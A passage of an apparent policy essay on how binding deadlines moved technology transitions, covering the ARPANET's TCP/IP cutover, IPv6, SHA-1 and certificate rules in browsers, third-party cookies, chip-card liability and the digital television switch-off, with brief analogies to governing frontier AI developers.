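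BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover* counts 200 ARPANET addresses in the host table of late January, so roughly a fifth of the network had permission to stay on NCP. A later survey in the same series, again titled *Who talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1983), ran on 1 and 2 February. By BTW Media's count, 115 of the 200 addresses accepted a remote login over TCP. Another 40 did not respond at all, though some of those computers may have been switched off. Alex McKenzie, who took part in the same email thread as Malis, dated the end of the conversion to June 1983, five months late.

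The deadline was binding even though many sites missed it. The DCA kept the date for the network as a whole and made each late site request an extension, which was almost always limited. If it had postponed the date for everyone, the sites that had done the work would have learned that they need not have hurried.

Sites also had a reason to switch besides the threat of being cut off. TCP/IP is a compatibility standard, so a host that kept NCP would have had fewer computers to communicate with as others dropped it. For many sites, an agreed date might have been enough without the threat. But the plan had called for the last host to finish by November 1982, and dozens were still unready in January even with a cut-off approaching. Without a cut-off, they would probably have taken much longer.

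### IPv6

The next change to the internet's basic protocol has had no cut-off date. The version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, now called IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw in the early 1990s that this would not be enough, and in 1995 they published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, which has more addresses than anyone is likely to need.

A device with only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. A network operator that adopts IPv6 must therefore also keep IPv4 running, or pay for translation, until everyone it wants to reach has switched. It bears the cost immediately, but much of the saving comes only when IPv4 is no longer needed.

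Nobody can make every network move from IPv4 to IPv6 sooner. The Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the IPv6 standard but carries no traffic, and the registries that hand out addresses do not control what networks do with them. Tens of thousands of separate networks carry the traffic, and one that refused IPv4 today would mostly be cutting off its own customers.

The shortage of IPv4 addresses put less pressure on networks to adopt IPv6 than once seemed likely. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and the regional registries exhausted most of their own stocks over the following years, but networks already had a way to share addresses. When a laptop at home requests a web page, the household's router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, adds a number to identify the connection and records the change in a table. When the reply arrives,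 the router looks up the number and passes the page to the laptop. An internet provider can do the same on a larger scale, putting many households behind one address. Networks can also buy spare addresses from others.

Sharing an address makes it harder for outsiders to connect to a device at home, and a website that blocks one abusive user may also block hundreds of innocent ones. But many established companies found sharing cheaper than moving to IPv6, so the shortage did not force them to move. Companies with millions of new customers and few IPv4 addresses had less choice. Mobile operators such as T-Mobile in the United States and Reliance Jio in India were among the first to use IPv6 on a large scale, as expected from the model.

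The US government tried to speed up the move to IPv6 through its own networks and purchases. In 2005 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to make their core networks able to carry IPv6 by June 2008. In 2010 it set deadlines of 2012 for public websites and 2014 for internal systems, and federal purchasing rules began to require equipment that supported IPv6. At the 2012 deadline, a government monitor showed that most federal websites still did not support IPv6. In 2020 the Office set a stricter goal: 20 per cent of agencies' networked equipment would use only IPv6 by the end of the 2023 financial year, 50 per cent by the end of 2024 and 80 per cent by the end of 2025.

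Purchasing rules gave manufacturers a reason to build IPv6 into their products, which made the change cheaper for everyone. The rules put less pressure on the agencies, which could own equipment that supported IPv6 without using IPv6. An agency that missed its deadline might have to explain why, but it did not lose its internet connection.

By Google's count, roughly half of its users reached it over IPv6 in 2025. This figure measures users rather than traffic, and the share varies widely between countries. Reaching half the users of such a large service is a considerable achievement for a change that nobody could compel, but it took 30 years, and most networks still have to support IPv4.

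### Was the ARPANET a special case?

InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* says the ARPANET had about 400 hosts and argues that today's internet is too large for another flag day. The French history *tcpip transition* instead stresses that the network depended entirely on the research agency ARPA, which could decree the end of NCP. Either the network's small size or its dependence on one funder could explain why IPv6 went differently, and both cast doubt on how well the lessons of 1983 apply elsewhere.

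The group's small size certainly helped, because one engineer could handle the complaints by telephone and officials could consider each exemption separately. But large groups have also met deadlines. Sweden switched the whole country to driving on the right in a single morning, and browser companies have since imposed deadlines on millions of websites. In both cases, those who set the deadline controlled something that everyone subject to it needed, namely the roads in Sweden and the browsers people use to reach websites.

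The more serious objection is that the ARPANET depended on one funder. This gave the DCA control of the switches and meant it had no paying customers to lose. It also let the agency close detours, since sites needed its permission to link the ARPANET to commercial networks. But the agency had no power beyond its own network, so it could not make a university abandon NCP on internal cables or order independent networks to convert. The objection is evidence that all five conditions rarely occur together, but not that the conditions are wrong. The two cases also can't show which condition matters most, because the ARPANET met all five at least roughly, while IPv6 lacked a controller, an enforcer and a barrier against detours.

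There are far fewer frontier developers than there were ARPANET sites, so they should be easier to track. But each is much larger, and cutting off one company with hundreds of millions of users might be harder than cutting off 40 university computers. ARPANET sites also didn't compete for customers, so a site with a month's exemption took no business from one that had converted on time. A frontier developer that got an extra month before it had to test its models could use that month to release a model ahead of its rivals.

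## How dominant companies have moved whole industries

The Defense Communications Agency could set a binding date because ARPANET sites depended on its switches. A company can have similar power if it is a gatekeeper, meaning that others must go through it to reach their customers or get something essential. Browser makers are gatekeepers for websites, and since 2013 they have used that power to change how millions of sites protect their visitors. Card networks pushed American shops to change in 2015, although they made latecomers pay for fraud instead of cutting them off. Google's position was at least as strong when it promised in 2020 to remove tracking cookies from its Chrome browser, but it dropped the plan.

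### How a browser decides which websites to trust

When someone visits a bank's website, encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic, but it doesn't help if the computer at the other end belongs to a thief. The bank's computer therefore first sends the browser a certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks that whoever requested the certificate controls that address, then signs the file in a way that is very hard to forge. The browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If the authority is not on the list, or the certificate has expired, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

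Websites buy certificates from certificate authorities, but a certificate is worth paying for only if browsers accept it. A browser maker can therefore set conditions for the authorities, and through them for websites it has never dealt with. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, have the most influence. They negotiate common rules with the authorities in a voluntary industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers'. The authorities can block a rule there, but a browser maker can still enforce it in its own software.

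### The retirement of SHA-1

To sign a certificate, an authority runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and signs only the fingerprint. The method is safe only while nobody can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who could produce one might ask an authority to sign an innocent certificate for the attacker's own website, then attach that signature to a forged certificate for a bank.

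In the early 2010s nearly every certificate relied on a hash function called SHA-1. According to Google's engineers in the Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), cryptographers had known since at least 2005 that it was weaker than intended, and the Forum's rules had recommended since 2011 that authorities abandon it as soon as possible. The recommendation had almost no effect. In 2013, 98 per cent of newly issued certificates still used SHA-1, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft to Stop Honoring SHA1 Certificates for SSL and Code Signing* (2013).

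A website had little reason to give up SHA-1 certificates before others did. They worked in every browser, while some older computers could not read the newer kind. Switching also did not fully protect the website's visitors, because an attacker could in principle forge a SHA-1 certificate for the site until browsers refused SHA-1 altogether.

Microsoft (2013) announced in November that certificate authorities in its programme could not issue SHA-1 certificates for websites after 1 January 2016. Windows would stop accepting existing ones a year later. Microsoft said it might change the dates after a review in mid-2015, depending on how attacks had progressed and how much equipment could not switch.

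In September 2014 Google added warnings to Chrome that would begin more than two years before the final date. The warnings depended on when a site's certificate would expire, and they grew more severe over three versions of the browser.

| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Minor errors |
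| June to December 2016 | No warning | Minor errors | Minor errors |
| 2017 or later | Minor errors | Lacking security | Insecure, with a red X |

An operator who bought a three-year SHA-1 certificate in late 2014 would see a warning almost at once, while one who bought a one-year certificate would see none. The warnings gave operators a small, immediate reason to choose the newer kind at their next purchase. They also showed that Google meant to keep its deadline, while still letting people visit the sites. Mozilla had agreed to the same dates by the end of that month, so operators could not count on visitors avoiding the problem by switching browsers.

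Some large customers still wanted more time. In 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, proposed that the Forum allow SHA-1 certificates for another year for a few very large companies. Microsoft endorsed the idea, although it had set the original deadline. The Forum dropped the proposal after researchers published a cheaper attack on SHA-1.

A cut-off could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, as Mozilla found when it began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates in January 2016. Some network appliances inspect encrypted traffic by replacing every site's certificate with their own, so if an appliance uses SHA-1, a ban affects all of a user's browsing. Mozilla recorded in *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* that the episode called for more care. It later introduced the full ban to a small share of Firefox users at a time, which let it find problems before they reached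 everyone.

Few websites still used SHA-1 certificates by the time the major browsers stopped accepting them. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reported that SHA-1 use fell from 3.5 per cent in May 2016 to 0.8 per cent in October. Chrome was to stop trusting public SHA-1 certificates at the end of January 2017, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016). Firefox finished its ban on 24 February, when it affected well under 0.1 per cent of web traffic by Mozilla's estimate. Microsoft was four months late. Its browsers began blocking the sites on 9 May, according to an update to its *SHA-1 deprecation countdown* (2016). The delay mattered little because a site that only Microsoft's browsers would load was already losing most of its visitors.

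*Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint the day before Firefox finished phasing out SHA-1. Producing them had taken about nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations, including a first phase equal to 6,500 years' work for a single processor. That is expensive, but a rich attacker could afford it. In their press release, CWI and Google (2017), the two institutions behind the work, complained that the industry had been too slow. This seems fair, since SHA-1's weaknesses had been known for 12 years, but on the web the deadlines had phased it out just about in time. Nearly every new certificate had still used SHA-1 when the advice was voluntary, and it had almost disappeared within about three years of Microsoft's announcement.

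Website operators paid for the change, though many could wait until their certificates were due for renewal. The change was harder on people with old devices. Facebook estimated in December 2015 that 3 to 7 per cent of browsers in use could not handle the newer certificates, and many of their users lived in poorer countries. The browser makers had good reason to protect the large majority, but people who could not afford a newer phone lost access to secure sites.

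### The "Not secure" label

A site with a certificate can use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Without one it uses plain HTTP, and anyone on the path between the site and its visitor can read or alter the pages. For many years browsers showed a padlock only on encrypted sites, so visitors to other sites had to notice that it was missing.

Browser makers gradually reversed this. In January 2017 Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. At about the same time, Firefox 51 put a red line through a grey padlock on HTTP login pages. DigiCert (2017), a certificate authority, told its customers that the warning would eventually cover all HTTP sites. In October 2017 Chrome extended its label to any HTTP page where a visitor typed something, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every HTTP page.

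Firefox users loaded just under 40 per cent of pages over HTTPS in December 2015. The share was about 46 per cent at the end of 2016, 67 per cent at the end of 2017 and 77 per cent at the end of 2018. The largest rise came in 2017, when Chrome's "Not secure" label applied only to some pages. Site operators may have been preparing for the full label, which Google had announced in September 2016, but they also had other reasons to switch. Google's search engine had slightly favoured encrypted sites since 2014, and browsers reserved some new features for them. The adoption figures alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to the label.

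Another likely cause was Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. Certificates had often cost money every year, and someone had to request and install each one by hand. Let's Encrypt gave them away and provided software that did this work. The software places a file requested by Let's Encrypt on a site to prove control of it, then fetches the certificate and renews it before it expires. Let's Encrypt had issued 100 million certificates by June 2017.

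Mozilla helped found Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, and Google sponsored it, so both were paying part of the cost of the change their browsers were pressing sites to make. This made the "Not secure" label much fairer, since a small charity or a hobbyist could comply for free. It did not help sites that nobody maintains any more. Dave Winer, a pioneer of blogging, objected that Google was stigmatising old pages on a web it did not own. But the label did not block those pages, so Google risked very little even where operators ignored it.

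### Removing an authority from the list

A browser maker can also stop accepting an authority's certificates altogether. The threat is severe because the authority would then have almost nothing to sell, but carrying it out breaks the websites of customers who did nothing wrong.

The certificate authority Symantec was the hardest case because, by Google's account, it had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates in 2015. In March 2017 Google's engineers said that an inquiry into 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, which Symantec's partners had issued over several years without proper supervision. Symantec called the claim exaggerated and said that only the 127 were faulty. Google could not reject a third of the web's certificates at once, so the browser makers agreed on a schedule for phasing them out. From December 2017 another authority had to run the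 systems that issued new Symantec certificates. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October it began rejecting all those from Symantec's old systems.

Mozilla had planned to finish in the same month but postponed the last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had still not replaced their certificates. Like the enforcer in the earlier model of a deadline, Mozilla briefly backed down, but Chrome was already rejecting the same certificates, so websites gained little from the delay.

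Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for a good price, $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in DigiCert. DigiCert issued free replacement certificates, but thousands of website operators still had to do unplanned work because of Symantec's failings.

Browser makers reduced that burden when they acted against Entrust, another long-established authority. In June 2024 Google said Entrust had shown a pattern of compliance failures and had not kept its promises to improve. Chrome would accept existing certificates until they expired, but none that first appeared in a public log after 11 November 2024. Mozilla set its cutoff at the end of that month. Entrust's customers could change supplier at their next renewal. Entrust began to resell another company's certificates, then sold its certificate business to the authority Sectigo in early 2025. A penalty that applies only to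 new products could also be useful against AI developers, because their customers may depend on models they already use.

Google had a conflict of interest in both cases because it had started its own certificate authority in 2017. Abuse was harder because authorities have to publish reports of their errors, and Mozilla discusses removals on a public mailing list before deciding. Mozilla, which had no certificates to sell, reached much the same conclusion as Google about both companies.

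### Shorter lives for certificates

Sometimes a certificate authority makes a mistake, or a web address changes hands while the old owner still has a valid certificate for it. The authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers have never had a fully reliable way to learn about revocations. They can, however, check an expiry date against a clock. Browser makers therefore wanted certificates to expire sooner, but the authorities' customers did not want to replace them more often.

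In 2017, when website certificates could last 39 months, Google proposed limiting them to about a year. Certificate authorities voted against the proposal by 24 to 1, and browser makers split evenly (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 185*, 2017). The one authority in favour was Let's Encrypt, whose customers already renewed automatically. A compromise of 825 days passed a few weeks later (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 193*, 2017).

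Google tried again in 2019 with a limit of 398 days. This time all seven browser makers voted yes, but the authorities voted 20 to 11 against, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote by citing three authorities' customer surveys about the plan. Of the 3,850 organisations that replied, 82 per cent were opposed. At two of the authorities, at least 70 per cent of respondents used no automation, so a shorter limit would mean more work by hand. The surveys show that website owners, who have no vote in the Forum, expected the burden to fall on them. However, the authorities had their own reasons to want this answer, and annoyed customers may have been more likely to reply.

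In February 2020 Apple told a CA/Browser Forum meeting in Bratislava that it would enforce the 398-day limit anyway (CA/Browser Forum, *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020*, 2020). Apple's devices would reject longer certificates with a stated start date of 1 September 2020 or later, while older ones would remain valid until they expired.

Apple's Safari had less than a fifth of browser use at the time, but online shops could not turn away everyone with an iPhone. Maintaining one certificate for Apple's customers and another for everyone else would have been more trouble than using a shorter-lasting certificate for everyone, so certificate authorities had little reason to keep selling longer-lasting ones. A company that controls access to a minority of customers can set a rule for the whole market when suppliers find it cheaper to make one version of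 their product than two. That may not hold for AI models, since a developer can offer different versions to different customers fairly easily.

Authorities could get round the rule by putting a false start date on a certificate. Forum members had done this several times to evade earlier deadlines, according to the text of the 2019 ballot. But authorities also had to enter their certificates in public logs, where a false date is easier to spot. Wilson (2020) gave public notice of Apple's rule in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*. In the same discussion, Wayne Thayer, who had run Mozilla's certificate programme, pointed out that the logs made violations easy to detect. An authority that broke the limit could eventually lose Apple's trust altogether, according to *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, a message on the Forum's mailing list.

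Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote that she would have preferred the Forum to decide, but that "the ball is already rolling". Mozilla and Google followed Apple. The Forum adopted the limit on 16 July 2020 (Goodwin 2020, *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year*), ten months after its members had rejected it.

Apple proposed the next reduction in 2024, in a draft that would cut certificate lifetimes to 45 days by 2027. Hundreds of system administrators complained. Slashdot's *Sysadmins Rage Over Apple's 'Nightmarish' SSL/TLS Cert Lifespan Cuts* reported a complaint from someone who had to supply certificates by hand to a vendor running about ten websites. Apple's final version set a limit of 47 days from March 2029, with smaller reductions before then. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 certificate authorities voted yes, none voted no and five abstained. All four browser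 makers that took part voted yes.

At least six of the authorities that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. Three of the five that abstained, including Entrust, had been opposed in 2019. The authorities may have changed their minds because Apple had shown that it could act without them, so by voting no they would only lose influence over the timetable. Another possible explanation is that software to automate renewal had become common by 2025, and some authorities sold it. Both probably played a part, since the long schedule looks like something the authorities negotiated, and a 47-day limit would have been hard for anyone to accept in 2017.

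The schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes has already begun. The certificate authority SSL.com has limited its certificates to 198 days since March 2026, according to an update to its notice *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027. When it reaches 47 days, an operator will need about eight certificates a year for each site, which is why Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, called automation essential. Shorter lifetimes should also make it easier to replace certificates that quantum computers could one day forge.

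Organisations with old equipment that cannot renew automatically will pay the most. Most of those who benefit are visitors to their sites, so it is reasonable to ask these organisations to pay something. They had more reason to complain in 2020, when one company gave them about six months' notice of a rule their suppliers had just voted down, than in 2025, when they got four years' notice.

### The cookies that Google kept

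A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. When the site includes an advertisement from another company, that company may be able to store a cookie too. It can then recognise the same browser on thousands of other sites and build a record of what the person reads and buys. These are called third-party cookies, and much web advertising came to depend on them.

Firefox began blocking third-party cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. In January 2020 Google promised to remove them from Chrome within two years. Chrome had roughly two-thirds of the browser market, so the change would have ended most of the remaining use of these cookies.

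In 2021 Google postponed its plan to block third-party cookies in Chrome until late 2023, and in 2022 it postponed the plan again, until the second half of 2024. In January 2024 it blocked the cookies for 1 per cent of Chrome users as a trial, much as the ARPANET had briefly refused NCP traffic. In April it postponed blocking them for everyone else until early 2025. That July it said it would keep the cookies and let users choose whether to allow them, and in April 2025 it decided not to add a new prompt for that choice.

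Google controlled the browser and could see which sites used the cookies, so it met two of the five conditions. It had trouble with a third, a working replacement. Google had designed a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. With these, Chrome would, for example, work out a user's broad interests and share a few of them with advertisers. Advertising companies complained that the tools performed worse than cookies, and websites feared losing revenue. By contrast, a website that moved from SHA-1 to its successor lost nothing once its visitors' browsers could read the new certificates.

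Google most clearly failed to meet the condition that a dominant company can withstand the consequences of cutting others off. Google sells advertising as well as making a browser. Without third-party cookies, it would still know a great deal about people who use its search engine and YouTube, while its smaller rivals in advertising would lose much of their information. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to favour its own business and not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved. Google also had to wait at least 60 days after announcing that it was ready to remove the cookies, so that the CMA could intervene.

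Advertising companies knew that Google could no longer carry out its threat by itself, so each had less reason to invest in the replacement. A replacement that few companies used was less likely to satisfy the CMA. The repeated postponements made this problem worse. The fifth condition was doubtful as well, because companies could also track people through email addresses or the distinctive settings of their devices.

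The CMA had a sound reason to step in, and it did not order Google to keep the cookies. Google may also have had commercial reasons to drop its plan to remove them, since it earns money from advertisements on other companies' sites. The CMA then released Google from its commitments in October 2025, and Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox. Companies that had spent years adapting to the new tools lost much of that investment, and those that had waited avoided the loss. Chrome users, who had no part in these decisions, continued to be tracked unless they changed their settings.

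Apple could block third-party cookies with far less trouble than Google because it had a smaller share of browsers and did not depend on web advertising. The companies best able to force a change on an industry may be the ones with the most to gain from it, and competition authorities will then want a say in how they do it. A large AI developer that tried to impose safety rules on its rivals would invite similar suspicion.

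### Chip cards and the liability shift

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect shops with the banks that issue cards. Older cards kept the account details on a magnetic stripe, which a criminal could copy onto a blank card. A chip creates a different code for every purchase, so copied data is of little use. The chip protects a purchase only if the bank has put one on the card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Before October 2015, the issuing bank usually covered the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in an American shop, so the shop gained little by buying a new terminal.

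The card networks introduced a liability shift, a rule that makes the party who has not migrated to chip cards pay for losses that migration would have prevented. Visa announced it in 2011 and the other three large networks followed in 2012, all setting 1 October 2015 as the start date for most shops. From then on, if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could read only the stripe, the shop's side paid. If the bank had not issued a chip card, it still paid.

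Suppose that a chip terminal costs $600 and lasts five years. A shop that expects $300 of counterfeit fraud a year will buy one, because the terminal would save it $1,500 over those five years. If it expects only $50 a year, it will not. The shops that don't switch are therefore the ones where failing to switch does the least harm. The networks don't have to cut these shops off, so they could enforce the rule against any number of them without losing their business. The rule works only if someone can measure the harm and trace it to whoever failed to prevent it. That was easy for card payments, because the network's records show how each terminal read each card, but it would often be hard for damage involving AI.

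Visa counted about 392,000 US shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, roughly 80 per cent of storefronts, in 2019. It also reported that counterfeit fraud was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015, but that figure covers only merchants that had upgraded, and Visa had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Federal Reserve estimates for the whole country show a smaller early effect. Fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that rise reflects the growth of online shopping, but criminals probably also switched to remote purchases because the chip could not stop them there.

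Fuel stations got more time because replacing the card reader in a pump could cost thousands of dollars and sometimes meant replacing the whole pump. The networks postponed the stations' original deadline of October 2017 to October 2020, and then to April 2021 during the pandemic. Until then, banks kept paying for counterfeit fraud at pumps. Judging by the earlier model, exempting the firms with the highest costs can help an enforcer, but this exemption lasted three and a half years.

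Other shops had bought chip terminals but could not use them for chip payments until a payment company had certified the system, and the queue for certification was long. B&R Supermarket, a small Florida grocery chain, said it had installed the equipment in time and was still waiting to be certified. In the four and a half months after the liability shift, it received 88 charges for disputed payments, worth about $9,000, compared with four in the same months a year earlier. In March 2016, B&R and another Florida shop sued the card networks on behalf of merchants in the same position. Later that year, Visa temporarily stopped passing counterfeit losses below $25 on to shops and limited how many charges a bank could send for one account.

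The merchants in B & R Supermarket v. Visa claimed that four competing networks had conspired to impose the same rule on the same day, not that the chips were a bad idea. If one network had waited, shops could have steered customers towards its cards, and that threat might have won them more time or lower fees. The networks denied conspiring. In 2020 a federal court in New York let the case proceed as a class action for merchants that had paid such charges in the first two years. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard agreed to pay $199.5 million to settle, after American Express and Discover had settled for smaller sums. No court decided whether the common date was illegal.

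It was reasonable to charge shops for fraud they had chosen not to prevent, but much less reasonable to charge a shop that had paid for the equipment and was waiting for someone else to approve it. Banks had to pay for new cards but no longer bore many of the fraud losses, and merchants complained that they had received nothing in return.

A separate date for each network might have been legally safer, but it would have given shops a reason to favour whichever network changed last. Rivals that agree on a common date risk a suit like this one, even if the change itself is worthwhile.

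## How regulators have moved telecommunications

Firms that obey a government's deadline don't risk the kind of lawsuit that followed the card networks' common date. A government can also license the airwaves, pass laws and spend public money, which no browser maker can do. Telecommunications regulators have used these powers with mixed results. In Europe they helped competing operators build compatible mobile networks at about the same time. In the United States they ended analogue television two and a half years after the first date Congress set. American telephone companies were supposed to start signing their calls by June 2021 to show who vouches for the caller, but many calls still arrive unsigned.

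### Europe's shared mobile standard

In the early 1980s European countries were building mostly incompatible mobile networks. A car phone bought in West Germany did not work in France, and manufacturers had to design different products for small national markets. In 1982 the national telephone administrations formed the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a digital system for the whole continent. Its initials, GSM, became the name of the standard.

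Even with a good design, operators had no reason to order networks for which nobody made phones, and manufacturers had no reason to develop phones for networks that nobody had ordered. On 7 September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries dealt with this problem by signing a memorandum in Copenhagen, according to *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), by their trade association, the GSMA. They promised to build their next networks to the common standard and to open them in 1991. *All agreed*, a history by the equipment maker Ericsson, credits the promise to build with creating a market that manufacturers could plan for, and the 1991 deadline with giving that market momentum. Operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in the autumn of 1988, according to Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007).

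Governments made it hard for operators to choose any standard other than GSM. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve two radio bands, 905–914 and 950–959 megahertz, exclusively for GSM by 1 January 1991, which would have left no room there for a rival digital system. Governments also awarded spectrum by comparing applicants' plans and supported having two competing GSM operators in each country (Temple, *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy*, 2007).

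Only two operators were ready on the launch date, 1 July 1991, according to Ericsson's *Run-up to the GSM premiere*. Ericsson's *Who was first* describes both. Mannesmann in Germany wrote to the ministry that it had met the terms of its licence, but it had no subscribers because there were no phones. In Finland, a former prime minister made the first commercial call on a network that covered parts of three cities. Hillebrand dates the first commercial networks, handheld phones and roaming (using a phone on another operator's network) to 1992. A penalty for lateness would have achieved little, since the operators were waiting for phones they didn't make. But the date had led operators and manufacturers to invest at the same time, and many were only about a year late.

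The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies and broadcasters, had required a single standard for analogue mobile networks. In 1988 it let operators choose their own digital technologies, and by the late 1990s they were using several incompatible ones. Many digital phones could still use the old analogue network when their owners travelled, so much of Americans' roaming depended on the standard the FCC had earlier required.

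In 2000 the United States had roughly 39 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people, compared with about 59 in Germany and 74 in Britain. GSM probably explains part of the difference, because a continent-wide market made equipment cheaper. But Americans also paid to receive mobile calls and had cheap landlines, and covering a thinly populated country costs more.

American competition did produce a valuable alternative to GSM. In GSM, up to eight phones share a radio channel by taking turns more than 200 times a second. The Californian company Qualcomm proposed a method known as CDMA, in which phones transmit at the same time on one wide channel and each mixes a different code into its signal. A receiver with a phone's code can pick out that phone's signal and treat the others as background noise. Many engineers doubted that CDMA would work outside a laboratory. American operators were free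 to try it because the FCC had not chosen a technology, and South Korea's government made it the national standard. When European engineers designed their third-generation networks in the late 1990s, they also chose a form of CDMA.

If every government had mandated GSM, perhaps nobody would have tested CDMA on a large scale. This is a strong argument against a worldwide mandate, but a weaker one against Europe's choice in 1987, when no operator had run a CDMA network. Europe benefited from a shared system for a decade and then adopted a method that others had proved. The directive was harder to change, and it reserved its bands for GSM until 2009, several years after European operators began building third-generation networks.

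European governments made a worse choice with television. In 1986 they required direct-broadcast satellites to use MAC, a family of analogue formats meant to lead to high-definition pictures. Sky, a British broadcaster, avoided the rule by renting space on another class of satellite and using the older format. Its rival BSB complied, lost a great deal of money and merged with Sky in 1990. That year an American company proposed fully digital high-definition television, and by 1993 the Europeans had given up on their analogue version.

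Operators had asked for GSM, while most broadcasters saw little use for MAC and could easily avoid it. A regulator is therefore less likely to mandate the wrong technology if the firms that must use it have already chosen it, though they may choose whatever suits them best. A safety standard that prescribed particular tests for AI models could go out of date faster than GSM or MAC, so it would need a quick way to replace those tests.

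### The end of analogue television

Digital technology lets a station broadcast one high-definition programme or several ordinary ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009) explained. Digital broadcasts also need less spectrum, and the US government wanted the spare channels for emergency services and mobile operators. Viewers who relied on an aerial and an old set would have to buy new equipment, while much of the benefit would go to others.

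The FCC lent each full-power station a second channel for digital broadcasts. In 1997 Congress required stations to give up their analogue channels by the end of 2006, but a station could keep its analogue channel in any area where 15 per cent or more of households could not yet receive digital television. Congress had in effect announced how many holdouts would make it back down. Digital sets still cost thousands of dollars, so broadcasters could safely assume that the exception would apply, and viewers had little reason to hurry.

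In 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build digital tuners into new televisions, starting with half of the largest models in 2004 and reaching almost all sets by 2007. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing that most households had cable or satellite television and would be paying for a tuner they never used. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2003 under a 1962 law that Congress had passed to make manufacturers include tuners for another set of channels. Many people did pay for a tuner they didn't need, but mass production made the tuners cheap, and shops eventually stopped selling new analogue-only sets.

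Congress then replaced the 85 per cent test with a fixed date, 17 February 2009. In 2008 the government auctioned much of the spectrum that the stations would vacate, raising about $19 billion. Congress set aside up to $1.5 billion for coupons towards converter boxes, which let old sets show digital broadcasts. Each household could request two coupons worth $40 each.

A coupon makes a household more willing to prepare for a switch-off when the date is uncertain. Suppose a household would pay $100 to avoid losing its television service, and a box costs $60. It will buy the box in advance only if it thinks the switch-off is more than 60 per cent likely. A $40 coupon lowers that threshold to 20 per cent. A subsidy therefore has the same effect as a more credible threat, and it is fairer when those who have to pay aren't those who gain.

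The FCC tested the switch in Wilmington, North Carolina, where the commercial stations turned off their analogue signals on 8 September 2008. It received 797 calls for help that day from an area with about 180,000 television households. Some callers had set up their boxes incorrectly, and others lived too far from the transmitter to receive the new signal. The result was encouraging, but the FCC had sent staff to prepare the town and could not give every American city the same attention.

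That same month, *Digital Television Transition* (2008), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that it was unclear whether the coupon programme could handle a rise in demand. In early January 2009 the programme reached its spending limit, partly because officials had to reserve money for coupons that people had requested but not used. New applicants went on a waiting list six weeks before the switch-off.

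Nielsen, which measures television audiences, counted households that would have received no television if the switch had happened on the day of its survey. Except for the June estimate, which Nielsen published after the switch, its figures come from Digital TV News' *6.5 Million U.S. Homes Still Unprepared for the Switch to Digital Television* (2009), TV Technology's *Five percent of U.S. households unprepared for DTV* and HispanicAd's *2.8M homes still unready for DTV Transition on June 12, 2009* (2009).

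| Date of Nielsen's count | Households completely unready |
|---|---|
| End of December 2008 | About 7.8 million |
| January 2009 | 6.5 million (5.7%) |
| 1 February 2009 | 5.8 million (5.1%) |
| May 2009 | 2.8 million (2.5%) |
| Mid-June 2009, after the switch | About 2.5 million (2.2%) |

On 11 February, six days before the deadline, the president signed a law moving it to 12 June. Another law added $650 million for coupons. Anna Gomez, then acting head of the agency that ran the coupon programme, defended the delay, saying that the unready households relied on broadcast television for local news and emergency warnings. According to the Congressional Research Service, hundreds of stations told the FCC that they would still stop analogue broadcasts on 17 February, and did.

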